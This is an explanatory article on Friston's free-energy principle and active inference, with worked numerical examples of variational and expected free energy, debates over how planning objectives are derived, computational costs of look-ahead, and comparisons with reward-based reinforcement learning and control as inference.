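# Active inference and the free-energy principle as a route to general AI

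## What are the free-energy principle and active inference?

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive and act, and a method for building artificial agents. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its world. It uses the model to estimate what is happening around it, and it acts so that its observations come to match what the model predicts. A designer sets the agent's goals in the same model, by giving a high probability to the outcomes the agent should bring about. The free-energy principle is the mathematical idea behind the theory. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed both from the mid-2000s onwards, at first to explain the brain. Since 2022 he and colleagues have also proposed active inference as a way to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that solve problems across domains at or beyond human level.

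The literature uses the same terms for a piece of mathematics, a hypothesis about neurons and an engineering method. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, says that authors usually conflate the free-energy principle with active inference, and gives the title of the field's textbook as an example. Distinguishing the three uses matters for AI because a reader can easily take support for one as support for another.

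### A principle, a brain theory and a recipe

The free-energy principle is about things in general. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) starts from a system whose state changes according to some law, with random noise added. The system must have characteristic states that it tends towards wherever it starts, much as a living body keeps returning to about the same temperature. It must also have a boundary, usually called a Markov blanket, which is a set of states through which the inside and the outside affect each other and which accounts for all the statistical dependence between them. The usual example is the skin. Given these assumptions, one can describe the inside as if it held probabilistic beliefs about the outside and kept adjusting its beliefs and actions to avoid improbable sensations.

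They write that many theories in biology address what things must do in order to exist, whereas they ask what must be true of things that do exist. By their own account, the answer is almost a tautology. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which "does not tell you how to throw a ball" but gives a physicist what is needed to simulate a particular throw. Experiments cannot refute the principle as mathematics, but they can show that some class of systems fails to meet its assumptions, or that a particular model predicts the wrong behaviour.

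The brain theory is a testable hypothesis. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) separates active inference as a principle from active inference as a "process theory", a proposal about the computations that brains perform and the biology that performs them. The best-known such proposal is predictive coding. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* describes higher brain regions sending predictions to lower ones, which send back the difference between prediction and input. The brain then adjusts its estimates to shrink that difference. Neuroscientists can look for these signals, and failing to find them in well-designed experiments would count against predictive coding but not against the principle.

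Engineers can use active inference as a recipe for building agents. They write a model of the agent's world, assign high probability to the outcomes the agent should reach, choose an algorithm that approximates the necessary inference, and let the agent act on the results. The recipe doesn't depend on neurons or on a correct theory of the cortex. Its value depends on how well the resulting agents perform compared with agents of other designs.

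### Surprise and free energy

A small example illustrates the quantities involved. A robot in a corridor cannot see whether a door round the corner is open or closed, but it has a draught sensor. The door's position is the hidden state, *s*, and the sensor reading is the observation, *o*.

The robot's **generative model** is a joint probability distribution, P(o, s), over hidden states and observations. It comes in two pieces here. The prior, P(s), gives each state of the door a probability of 0.5 before the robot has sensed anything. The likelihood, P(o|s), is the probability of a reading given the state: the sensor fires with probability 0.9 if the door is open and 0.2 if it is closed. (An agent that acts over time also needs a piece for how states change from one moment to the next, and how its own actions alter that.)

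The sensor fires. Under the model, the probability of this was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, which statisticians call the model evidence. **Surprise** is the negative logarithm of this number, −ln P(o), so here it is −ln 0.55 = 0.598 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Less probable observations have higher surprise. Da Costa and colleagues warn that "surprise" is a technical term and that the agent need not experience anything. "Belief" is also technical and means a probability distribution, not a conviction.

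Bayes' rule then gives the right belief about the door, called the exact posterior. The probability that it is open is 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.818, and the probability that it is closed is 0.182.

With two states the arithmetic is trivial. The trouble is that P(o) is a sum over every possible state of the world, and a world with a hundred independent yes-or-no features has about 10<sup>30</sup> states. Kenny calls the sum "obviously intractable" for a brain. So the agent works with an approximate belief, Q(s), which it can improve by degrees, and scores it with **variational free energy**:

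F = E<sub>Q</sub>[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

The symbol E<sub>Q</sub> means the average over states, weighted by Q. The agent has everything inside the bracket, since Q is its own belief and P(o, s) is its own model. It can therefore evaluate the expression without computing the difficult sum.

To see why a low F is a good thing, one more definition is necessary. The **Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** of Q from another distribution P is the sum, over all states, of Q(s) ln [Q(s)/P(s)]. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. (It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping Q and P generally changes the result.) A line of algebra turns the formula for F into

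F = D<sub>KL</sub>[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)] − ln P(o)

which is the divergence of the agent's belief from the exact posterior, plus the surprise. Since the divergence is never negative, F can never fall below surprise. It is an upper bound, and the gap between the two measures how wrong the belief is.

Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, write the same quantity another way, as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the divergence of the belief from the prior, meaning how far the agent has moved from what it thought beforehand. Accuracy is the average log-likelihood of the observation under the belief. Here are three beliefs the robot might hold after the sensor fires, with rounded values in nats.

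| Belief (open, closed) | F | Gap above surprise | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (unchanged prior) | 0.857 | 0.260 | 0 | −0.857 |
| 1, 0 (certainty) | 0.799 | 0.201 | 0.693 | −0.105 |
| 0.818, 0.182 (exact posterior) | 0.598 | 0 | 0.219 | −0.379 |

If a robot ignores its sensor, its belief has zero complexity but low accuracy. Jumping to certainty lets it fit the reading best, but makes complexity high. F is lowest when the robot's belief is the exact posterior, where the bound equals surprise.

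None of this is unique to active inference. Kenny traces the idea of perception as unconscious inference to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. He traces the variational method to Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators, who saw that approximate Bayesian inference minimises a quantity with the same mathematical form as Helmholtz's free energy in thermodynamics, though it involves no heat or work. Machine-learning researchers use the same quantity with its sign reversed and call it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

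What Friston added was action. By revising its belief the robot can bring F down to 0.598 and no lower. To get further it has to change the observation itself. Suppose the designer wants the door shut and writes this into the model as a prior of 0.95 on "closed". A firing sensor now has probability 0.235 and a surprise of 1.448 nats, while a silent one has a surprise of 0.268. However the robot adjusts its belief, F stays at or above 1.448 for as long as the sensor fires. If the robot pushes the door shut, the sensor will be silent four times out of five. The goal has entered as a prediction, and action fulfils it. (A planning agent has to weigh observations that it has not made yet, for which the recipe uses a related score called expected free energy.)

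A common objection is that agents that exist to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, report that friends and colleagues "invariably" responded this way. They answer that people do this when they go to bed, but can't stay there because they eventually become dehydrated or low on blood sugar, which are highly surprising states for that type of creature. This is a fair reply for animals, whose bodies determine what is normal for them. For a machine, someone has to put the equivalent of thirst into the model, because a robot whose model predicted darkness and silence would minimize surprise by staying in the dark room.

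### Why the principle does not recommend the recipe

The free-energy principle's claim that everything that persists minimises free energy is too general to show that this is the right way to build an intelligent machine. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), the white paper that proposed building AI this way, extends the description to systems of any scale "from rocks to rockstars". An engineer cannot use a description that fits a rock to determine which of two robots is more intelligent. The description would also fit a robot trained quite differently, for instance by rewards, provided that the robot has characteristic states and a boundary, so the principle supports rival methods as much as the one the paper proposes.

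A second gap lies between behaving as if performing inference and actually computing it. Under the principle, a system can be described as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations. That description may apply even to a thermostat, which contains no probabilities. The recipe calls for an agent that stores a probability distribution and lowers F step by step on a computer. This may be an excellent way to get adaptive behaviour, but the as-if description of other systems is no evidence that it is.

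The free-energy principle does not supply the generative model, which contains the agent's knowledge and goals. According to Kenny, it does not fix one exact definition of expected free energy either. A physicist, Kenny says, would describe the agent with continuous random dynamics, while an engineer would use a finite list of states and discrete time steps, which makes the mathematics much simpler. Taking the engineer's approach, Kenny derives perception and action together by minimising a single constrained KL divergence. This uses standard approximation methods from machine learning and does not appeal to the principle. The resulting criterion equals variational free energy for perception. For action, it differs by one term from a version of expected free energy that active inference researchers had not been using. The derivation shows that one can arrive at an active inference agent without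 the physics, but not which approach produces agents that perform better.

Friston, Parr and colleagues do not really dispute the gap. Their 2025 paper, *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, calls the principle a "somewhat tautological description" and explains how to apply it by specifying preferred states as priors in a generative model and then running standard inference schemes on that model. The engineering step is specifying the preferred states, which the designer has to choose. The paper also mentions open systems, including certain reaction-diffusion systems, for which nobody has established a comparable description.

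The white paper argues that AI research should ask what intelligence must be, given that intelligent systems exist in a universe like ours, and should take its design rules from the answer. It points to cybernetics, the mid-20th-century study of self-regulating systems, which found general rules such as feedback by abstracting from particular organisms. This is a sensible reason to try the approach, but only the performance of actual agents can show whether it beats the alternatives.

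### From neuroscience to a proposal for AI

Friston began with perception. *A theory of cortical responses* (2005) treats the brain activity that a stimulus evokes as an attempt to minimise the free energy the stimulus induces, and learning as the same process averaged over many stimuli. It predicts that sensory cortex should form a hierarchy whose upward and downward connections work differently. It also uses the theory to explain known electrical responses, such as the one that follows an unexpected sound in a repetitive series. Friston, Kilner and Harrison added action a year later in *A free energy principle for the brain* (2006). They argue that a system can lower its free energy either by changing the beliefs it encodes, which is perception, or by changing how it samples the environment, which is action.

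The 2009 paper that answered the dark-room objection also described working agents, and its title challenged the standard way of training them. In one simulation, Friston and colleagues built an agent whose model predicted that it would move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping chaotic path. Left alone, the agent's state would have decayed to zero. They made the prediction extremely confident, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003, so the agent could not resolve the mismatch by revising the prediction and had to move instead. It followed the path even when outside forces disturbed it. With action switched off, the same forces pushed it about at random. The paper also addressed the mountain-car problem, a benchmark in which an underpowered car must first back away from a hill to gather enough speed to climb it. Friston and colleagues specified where the car should end up as a probability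 distribution over states, used no reward, and obtained behaviour that matched the solutions of standard methods. They called it a proof of concept, which seems right for a toy problem with a known answer.

By 2010 Friston was presenting free energy as a candidate for a unified theory of the brain. In an outside summary, *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning* describes the aim as using a single minimisation to explain how organisms resist decay, perceive and learn, and choose what to do.

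The agents of 2009 acted more by reflex than by planning. Their models did not represent action; they made predictions, and the agent acted from moment to moment to make its observations match them. An agent that compares courses of action needs a model in which actions have consequences, which is easier to write with discrete states and discrete time. A 2012 paper, *What is value*, moved in this direction by having the agent choose the action whose next observation would have the lowest free energy on average. Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013) looked beyond the next observation in *The anatomy of choice*. They gave the agent a prior belief that its actions would minimise the KL divergence between the states it desires and the states it can attain, and showed that familiar parts of decision theory, including expected utility and exploration bonuses, followed from this.

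In their 2020 synthesis, Da Costa and colleagues presented what was by then a standard design. The agent's world is modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process, a common format in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent sees the state only through noisy observations. One table of numbers links states to observations, another gives the transitions under each action, and a third holds the agent's beliefs about its starting state. The agent observes, infers what caused its observations, scores its possible courses of action, acts, and repeats the cycle. The paper also lists twenty kinds of application, nearly all in psychology and neuroscience, such as eye movements, reading, addiction, hallucinations, and the firing of dopamine cells. Three are engineering problems: the mountain car, the video game Doom, and work on scaling the method up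 with machine learning. Active inference was thus still young as a technology for AI in 2022, when the white paper proposed it as the basis for the field's next decade. Many of the white paper's authors were at the research laboratory of the company VERSES AI.

The white paper opposed the dominant approach, reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise the total reward it can expect over time. Researchers had combined this with large neural networks, and by 2022, as Mazzaglia and colleagues recount, the resulting agents could play video games, master board games and carry out tasks with robots. These successes encouraged the view that more data and bigger networks would achieve most of what AI needed, but the white paper rejected "merely" adding these as a route to general intelligence. In the same year Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then chief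 AI scientist at Meta, also doubted that the prevailing methods would suffice. He proposed machines that learn a predictive model of the world, largely by observing it, and use the model to plan actions that keep a set of built-in costs low. His proposal is much closer to active inference than reward training is, since it also plans with a central world model, but it defines an agent's goals as costs to minimise and does not need a probability distribution over preferred outcomes.

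## How does an active inference agent decide what to do?

An active inference agent decides by predicting what would follow from each course of action open to it and scoring the predictions. Researchers call the score **expected free energy**, or G, and a lower G is better. The robot in the corridor could lower its free energy only for a sensor reading that it already had, whereas G lets an agent compare readings that it has not made yet. Each candidate course of action is a **policy**, which in active inference means a sequence of actions such as "forward, forward, left". (In reinforcement learning the same word means a rule from situations to actions.)

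### One turn of the cycle

The standard agent stores its generative model in arrays of numbers, labelled with letters. The A array holds the probability of each observation in each hidden state. It has one column per state, and each column adds up to one. For the robot's draught sensor, the column for an open door would hold 0.9 for firing and 0.1 for staying silent. The B array holds the probability of each next state given the present state and an action, so it contains one square table per action. In the table for "push", nearly all the probability would go to "closed", whatever state the door started in.

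The C array holds the agent's preferences. It gives the **preference distribution**, P*, the probability the designer assigns to each outcome the agent is to bring about. In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) calculate P* from utilities by raising *e* to the power of each utility and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Only the differences between utilities matter, so adding 10 to every utility leaves P* unchanged.

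*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes the cycle that uses these arrays. When an observation arrives, the agent revises its beliefs about hidden states by lowering variational free energy, F. It does this separately under each policy, because what it should believe about its current state depends on its past actions. Then, for each policy, it multiplies its current belief by the B table for the next action to get a predicted state, and multiplies that by A to get predicted observations. It repeats this for each step up to the horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. It computes G at each future step and adds up the results.

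A softmax function turns the totals into probabilities:

Q(π) = exp[−G(π) − F(π)] / Σ<sub>π′</sub> exp[−G(π′) − F(π′)]

Here π stands for a policy, and F(π) measures how badly the policy fits the observations so far. A policy that the agent has evidently not been following therefore gets less weight. If policies include the same past actions, only G distinguishes them.

To act, the agent can then sample a policy from these probabilities or take the next action of the most probable one. Torresan and colleagues' agents add up the probabilities of all the policies that have the same next action and take the action with the largest total. Agents often also have a precision parameter, which Mazzaglia and colleagues describe as an inverse temperature over policies. Raising it makes the choice less random.

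Learning happens more slowly. At intervals, the agent revises A and B using the observations it has collected and the states it inferred from them. Meanwhile, each new observation starts another turn, in which the agent plans again.

### Two ways to write the score

G compares two distributions over the future. Q(o, s|π) is what the agent predicts under a policy. P*(o, s) is its model with the preferences written in: each observation gets the probability P*(o), and the agent keeps its own beliefs about which states go with which observations. For one future step,

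G(π) = E<sub>Q</sub>[ln Q(s|π) − ln P*(o, s)]

Replacing P*(o, s) with P*(o) Q(s|o, π) and rearranging gives

G(π) = −E<sub>Q</sub>[ln P*(o)] − E<sub>Q(o|π)</sub> D<sub>KL</sub>[Q(s|o, π) ‖ Q(s|π)]

The first term is the average surprise of the predicted outcomes under P*, and its negative is the policy's **pragmatic value**. The expectation after the second minus sign is the **epistemic value**, or expected information gain, which measures how far the agent expects an observation to move its beliefs. Because this value is subtracted, a policy from which the agent expects to learn gets a lower score.

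The literature also writes G as **risk** plus **ambiguity**:

G(π) = D<sub>KL</sub>[Q(o|π) ‖ P*(o)] + E<sub>Q(s|π)</sub> H[P(o|s)]

Risk is the divergence of predicted outcomes from preferred ones. H is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution. Ambiguity is therefore how uncertain the agent would still be about the observation if it knew the state. A sensor that fires at random has high ambiguity.

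The two forms are equal because information gain is symmetrical. The agent expects an observation to reveal as much about the state as the state would reveal about the observation, and this amount is H[Q(o|π)] − E<sub>Q(s|π)</sub> H[P(o|s)]. Substituting it for the information gain in the first form gives the risk, −E<sub>Q</sub>[ln P*(o)] − H[Q(o|π)], plus the ambiguity, E<sub>Q(s|π)</sub> H[P(o|s)].

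Some designers write preferences over hidden states instead, and define risk as the divergence of Q(s|π) from P*(s). In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) rightly treat this as a distinct cost function, because it can rank policies differently. With the same A array, risk over states is never lower than risk over observations, and the gap varies between policies. De Vries and colleagues also point out that G reduces to KL control, an existing method that steers predicted states towards a target distribution, if the information terms are removed, and to Bayesian experimental design, which chooses whichever observation would be most informative, if risk is removed.

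When an agent is still learning the arrays A and B, its expected free energy includes a further term, **novelty**, which is the expected information gain about those arrays. This term is subtracted, which draws the agent towards parts of the world that its model does not yet describe well.

### A choice between food, shock and a cue

Suppose that food is on the left or the right with equal probability, and an electric shock is on the other side. The agent can gamble on a side, read a cue that reveals where the food is, or read a blank cue. Reading either cue leads to a neutral outcome, with neither food nor shock. The designer sets P* to 0.75 for food, 0.20 for neutral and 0.05 for shock, and gives the agent no preference about what a cue displays.

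A gamble brings food half the time and a shock half the time, so its average surprise under P* is −0.5 ln 0.75 − 0.5 ln 0.05 = 1.642 nats. Either outcome reveals which side the food was on, so the agent goes from even odds to certainty and gains ln 2 = 0.693 nats of information. Subtracting this gain from the average surprise gives G = 0.949. The informative cue has a surprise of −ln 0.20 = 1.609 and the same information gain, so its G is 0.916. The blank cue has the same surprise as the informative one but provides no information, so its G is 1.609.

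| Option | Surprise under P* | Information gain | G | Probability | G, shock at 0.01 | Probability, shock at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble on a side | 1.642 | 0.693 | 0.949 | 0.39 | 1.727 | 0.23 |
| Read the cue | 1.609 | 0.693 | 0.916 | 0.41 | 0.916 | 0.51 |
| Read the blank cue | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 | 0.20 | 1.609 | 0.26 |

The last two columns use a slightly different P*, (0.79, 0.20, 0.01). The designer has moved only four percentage points of probability, but the gamble goes from almost as likely as the cue to the least likely option, less likely than even the blank cue. Because G depends on the logarithm of P*, the change makes a shock 2.996 nats worse than a neutral outcome, up from 1.386. Small probabilities in the C array therefore need the most care.

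The risk-and-ambiguity form gives the same totals. All three options have zero ambiguity, so G equals the risk. Ambiguity becomes nonzero if we replace the blank cue with an arrow that points left or right at random. The arrow's risk is only 0.916, the same as the informative cue's, because the agent predicts the same spread of readings from both. But its ambiguity is 0.693, so G is again 1.609.

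Sajid and colleagues consider it an advantage that an active inference agent needs no separate parameter to weigh exploration against reward, though they acknowledge that the precision of its priors plays a similar role. In this example, the designer still sets the weight by choosing how extreme to make P*. The change to the preferences added 0.78 nats to the penalty for a gamble, which is more than the maximum possible information gain of 0.693 nats.

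G also counts information in an option's favor whether or not the agent can use it. The gamble gets the full 0.693 nats even when the agent learns where the food was by getting a shock and has no moves left. A decision-maker who valued information only for the better choices it allows would give that information no value.

The probabilities also depend on how the designer lists the options. If "go left" and "go right" were separate policies, each would have a G of 0.949, and the combined probability of gambling would be 0.56 instead of 0.39. An agent that always chose the policy with the lowest G would read the cue under either list. With the original list, a precision of 10 brings the agent closer to that behavior, giving the cue a probability of 0.58, the gamble 0.42, and the blank cue less than 0.001.

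### Does the score follow from the free-energy principle?

The usual argument for G is by contradiction. Under the free-energy principle, an agent lowers free energy in everything it does, including choosing policies. An agent that expected to choose policies leading to high free energy would contradict this, so its prior over policies must favour low future free energy. Because the agent does not know its future observations, it averages free energy over the ones it predicts, which gives G. *From pixels to planning* (2024) summarises this step by saying that planning emerges once one places priors over paths that minimise G.

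Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute that G is the quantity this argument calls for. They look for a proper extension of F to a future step and require two things of it. Like F, it should measure the divergence between the agent's belief after an observation and its generative model. It should also be an upper bound on surprise, since surprise is what the principle tells agents to reduce. They find a quantity that meets both conditions and call it the free energy of the future, or FEF:

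FEF(π) = E<sub>Q</sub>[ln Q(s|o) − ln P*(o, s)]

The formula for the FEF differs from the one for G only in using Q(s|o), the belief the agent would hold after the observation, instead of Q(s|π), the belief it holds beforehand. G therefore equals the FEF minus the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to explore is in G "by construction" and does not come from variational inference. They add that G is normally a lower bound on expected surprise, so an agent can reduce G by widening the gap between G and expected surprise.

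They also write that FEF actively discourages exploration, because information gain appears in it with a plus sign. The result is milder in the food example, where an equal improvement in the accuracy term cancels the penalty on information. The FEF of each option is therefore its surprise under P*, which is 1.642 for the gamble and 1.609 for either cue. An agent that minimised FEF would be indifferent between the informative cue and the blank one. It would have no reason to seek information, so curiosity does not follow from minimising free energy into the future.

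Their own proposal is the free energy of the expected future, or FEEF, which is the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it prefers. It rewards information as G does and reduces to ordinary F once the observation has been made, so one objective can serve for both perception and planning. But FEEF equals G minus ambiguity, a difference they describe as an extra exploratory drive. In the food example this is a defect, because the arrow that points at random would score 0.916, the same as the cue that reveals the food.

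De Vries and colleagues' 2025 paper derives planning with G as variational inference. They multiply the generative model and the preferences by additional factors, which they call epistemic priors. One favours policies that leave many future states open, another favours states that produce predictable observations, and a third favours observations that would teach the agent about its model's parameters. They prove that the variational free energy of this enlarged model equals the average G of the policies plus a complexity term, which measures how far beliefs move from the original model. Minimising this free energy yields the familiar softmax over policies, with complexity as an additional penalty.

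The proof holds, but it doesn't answer Millidge and colleagues' question of why an agent should have these priors. In the revised paper of the same title, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) state that the epistemic priors do not encode intuitive preferences and that they constructed these priors so that G would appear. Information-seeking is therefore stipulated here as well, only in a different part of the formula. The priors are also unusual because they depend on the agent's posterior. They change during inference instead of being fixed beforehand, so the computation has to search for a belief that is consistent with the priors it generates. Nuijten and colleagues report that this search converged in all their tests.

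The 2025 version had no simulations, but the revision tested the idea in a T-shaped maze similar to the food example, with a reward in one of two arms and a cue showing which. Over 200 runs, the agent with epistemic priors always read the cue and found the reward. Two comparison agents without these priors never read the cue and found the reward in 48% and 52% of runs. So the added priors produce the behaviour, wherever they come from.

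*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, shows that the epistemic priors put G into the objective but do not make the result a proper plan. The result can be too optimistic, because an agent that infers its actions from the assumption that it will reach its goal can also infer that chance events will go its way. For example, someone who assumes they will be rich may conclude that they will buy a lottery ticket and that the ticket will win. The paper adds a correction, which Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues had published in 2024, that stops the agent from counting on luck. In three grid worlds, agents with both the epistemic priors and the correction did better than agents that lacked either.

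The paper also rewrites the epistemic priors as entropy terms added to ordinary free energy, so that only the choice of those terms is specific to active inference. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) likewise presents active inference as one of several methods that share a free energy and differ in their entropy corrections. This description seems right. A designer may have good reasons to use G, and Millidge and colleagues grant that their argument is no reason to avoid it. They also analyze only discrete time and allow that G might still be derived in continuous time. For now, G is a sensible design choice that is consistent with the free-energy principle but not required by it.

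### The cost of looking ahead

An agent with four actions has 4<sup>T</sup> policies of T steps, which is 16 at two steps, about a million at ten and about a trillion at twenty. The basic recipe scores every one of them. Storing a full joint belief over the future is even harder. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries's maze has five locations, four actions, two possible observations and two possible positions for the reward. A table of the joint belief for four steps ahead has 180,256 entries, and by the same formula, a fifth step would increase that to about 3.4 million.

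Fixed sequences have another weakness, which appears when the food example has a second move. Suppose a gamble is final, so an agent that goes left stays there. "Go left and stay" scores 0.949 twice, or 1.897 in total. "Read the cue, then go left" scores 0.916 + 0.949 = 1.865, which is hardly better, because the agent predicts the outcome of the second move from its present belief, under which going left still has only an even chance of being right. The calculation leaves out the obvious strategy of reading the cue and then going wherever it points.

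Friston and colleagues addressed this in *Sophisticated Inference* (2020). Champion and colleagues explain the idea in *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021): instead of wondering what would happen if it did something, the agent wonders what it would then believe about what would happen. Write *b* for its present belief, *a* for an action, G<sub>1</sub> for the one-step score, and *b′* for the belief it would hold after observing *o*. The score is then recursive:

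G(b, a) = G<sub>1</sub>(b, a) + E<sub>o</sub> E<sub>a′</sub>[G(b′, a′)]

The agent averages over the observations it might receive and, for each one, over the actions *a′* it would probably take next. In the food example, if the agent reads the cue now, it will know where the food is when it makes its second move. If it then takes the best action, the second move adds −ln 0.75 = 0.288, bringing the total to 1.204. If it gambles instead, it is stuck with either food or a shock and has nothing left to learn, for a total of 2.590. The softmax makes reading the cue four times as probable as gambling, whereas the fixed sequences were almost equally probable.

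Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries compared agents that score fixed sequences of actions with agents that use sophisticated inference. In their maze, reading a cue sends the agent to a random location, so its best next move depends on where it lands. A safe alternative was worth a third as much as the goal. Agents that scored fixed sequences read the cue in 66% of 200 runs and reached the goal in 61%. Agents using sophisticated inference always read the cue and reached the goal in 94%. The first group replanned after every step, but this helped only in the runs where they read the cue.

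Sophisticated inference makes better choices but needs more computation, because its search tree branches over observations as well as actions. With four actions and two observations, there are eight branches at every step and about a billion paths after ten steps. The original scheme limits the search by dropping a branch once the probability of its action falls below a threshold. Paul and colleagues object, in *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023), that the agent may then miss a preferred outcome deeper in the tree. They instead use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final step and scores each action in each state once, however many paths lead there. Computation then grows in proportion to the planning horizon, although the agent still needs a table covering every state. The tree grows further in games and joint tasks when an agent models a partner, as in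 *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), because the agent has to alternate between its own actions and the partner's.

Treating planning as inference is another way to reduce computation. De Vries and colleagues favour it partly because the computation yields a usable plan even if interrupted at any point, which a robot with a few milliseconds to respond would need. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries split the belief about the future into a separate piece for each time step, so its size grows linearly with the horizon. Their agent could look 20 steps ahead in a small grid world with a key and a locked door, where the standard table-based methods could not run. It still took 3,000 optimisation steps to plan each move.

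For larger problems, researchers replace parts of the calculation with neural networks. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe amortisation, in which a network learns from earlier computations to produce an answer directly. Applied to action, this resembles a habit, because the network proposes an action without any search. Networks can also work alongside Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures, concentrating on the branches that have looked best so far. Cooper and a co-author (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, use G itself in such a search to estimate the value of the future from the point where the search stops. These methods make long horizons computationally feasible by no longer comparing every policy. An agent acting from habit does not compute G for its current situation, so the quality of its choice depends on how well the network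 generalises from its training.

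## Is a preference written as a prior different from a reward?

The designer's wishes enter G through the preference distribution, P*. The formula that turns utilities into P* does the same for any reward function R(o), here with a scaling factor, β:

P*(o) = exp[βR(o)] / Σ<sub>o′</sub> exp[βR(o′)]

Taking logarithms gives ln P*(o) = βR(o) − c, where c is the same for every outcome. The positive number β, called the inverse temperature, sets how strongly P* favours high rewards. A prior can also be converted into a reward by using ln P*(o) as the reward. In the food example, the probabilities of 0.75 for food, 0.20 for a neutral outcome and 0.05 for a shock become rewards of −0.288, −1.609 and −2.996. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) agrees that "log priors can be interpreted as reward functions and vice-versa".

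A preference distribution therefore holds the same information as a reward function. Any difference between the two approaches comes from how the agent uses that information. A reinforcement learning agent maximises expected reward, while an active inference agent minimises G, which contains more than the expected value of ln P*.

### A lottery that a reward maximiser would refuse

Suppose P* assigns probability 0.7 to a good outcome and 0.3 to a bad one. The agent can see which one occurs, so ambiguity is zero and G is just the divergence of predicted from preferred outcomes. The agent can choose either the good outcome for certain or a lottery that gives the good outcome with probability 0.7 and the bad one with 0.3.

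| Option | Expected ln P* | Entropy of the outcome | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome for certain | −0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |
| 70/30 lottery | −0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |

A maximiser of ln P* takes the certain outcome. The active inference agent takes the lottery, because its predictions then match P* exactly.

The entropy column explains the disagreement. Da Costa and colleagues show that in a fully observed problem, G equals the expected surprise of future states under P* minus their entropy, so uncertainty about the outcome counts in an option's favor. The other decomposition of G treats the same 0.611 nats as information gain, because the agent would learn the lottery's result by playing. The term that makes the agent curious therefore also makes it gamble, even though it would learn only the result of a lottery it could have declined.

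Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer meant by 0.7. If the designer wants a robot to split its patrols 70 to 30 between two corridors, the mixture is correct. But if 0.7 was meant to express how much better the good outcome is, the agent has given up a guaranteed good outcome and gained nothing. Translating rewards into priors assumes this second meaning.

Making the preferences extreme enough changes the agent's choice. If β doubles, P* becomes 0.845 and 0.155, and the agent still chooses the lottery, which has a G of 0.066 against 0.169 for the certain outcome. It switches to the certain outcome at a β of about 2.4, when P* gives the good outcome a probability of about 0.88. By contrast, multiplying every reward by the same positive number would not change an ordinary reward maximiser's choices. If the active inference agent could set the lottery's odds, it would set them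 equal to P* at any finite β, and those odds approach certainty only as β grows without limit.

### What the equivalence theorems prove

Da Costa and colleagues study the limit as β goes to infinity, assuming that the agent knows how its actions affect the world and which states bring reward, and that it plans over a finite number of steps. They prove that in this limit the sequence of actions with the lowest G also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie, the agent takes the one whose future states have the highest entropy, which they describe as keeping its options open.

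An agent that reacts to what happens can do better than one that follows the best fixed sequence of actions. Reinforcement learning therefore uses a stricter standard, Bellman optimality, which requires that no other rule for choosing actions would bring more expected reward from any state at any time. Backward induction, a dynamic programming method, can find such a rule by working back from the final step.

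The usual active inference scheme meets this standard only when it plans one step ahead, because it scores fixed sequences of actions and so leaves out strategies such as reading the cue and then going wherever it points. Da Costa and colleagues prove that sophisticated inference, by contrast, is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps, and that in the limit it coincides with backward induction. Both results also hold in partially observed worlds if the agent infers the hidden states exactly. They add that the published version of sophisticated inference generally doesn't infer them exactly, so how much reward it collects in practice depends on how good its approximations are.

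These theorems show that an active inference agent can be made to maximise reward, not that it normally does. In a problem with finitely many options, some finite β is enough, as 2.4 was in the lottery, but the necessary value rises as the options get closer in expected reward. A designer cannot avoid choosing a value by writing the limiting distribution directly into the C array. That distribution gives zero probability to everything except the best outcomes, so any policy that could produce a lesser outcome has an infinite G, and the agent cannot rank such policies against each other. As β grows, the information terms also shrink relative to reward until they only break ties, so an agent set up to match a reward maximiser loses most of the curiosity that is supposed to distinguish it from one.

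### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning researchers have their own way of turning rewards into probabilities, called control as inference. They add an imaginary yes-or-no variable to the model at each time step for whether the agent is behaving optimally. The probability of "yes" for a given state and action is *e* raised to the power of the reward. (This requires rewards of zero or less, which can be arranged by subtracting a constant.) The agent then assumes that the answer is "yes" and infers which actions it is taking. Actions that bring high rewards come out as more probable.

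*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) writes both methods in a common notation and finds that they differ mainly in where they encode the goal. Active inference puts it in a prior over observations, while control as inference puts it in the likelihood of the optimality variable. As a result, the active inference objective contains an expected information gain, which leads the agent to seek out informative observations. The control as inference objective lacks that term but has one that favours varied actions, so the agent explores at random.

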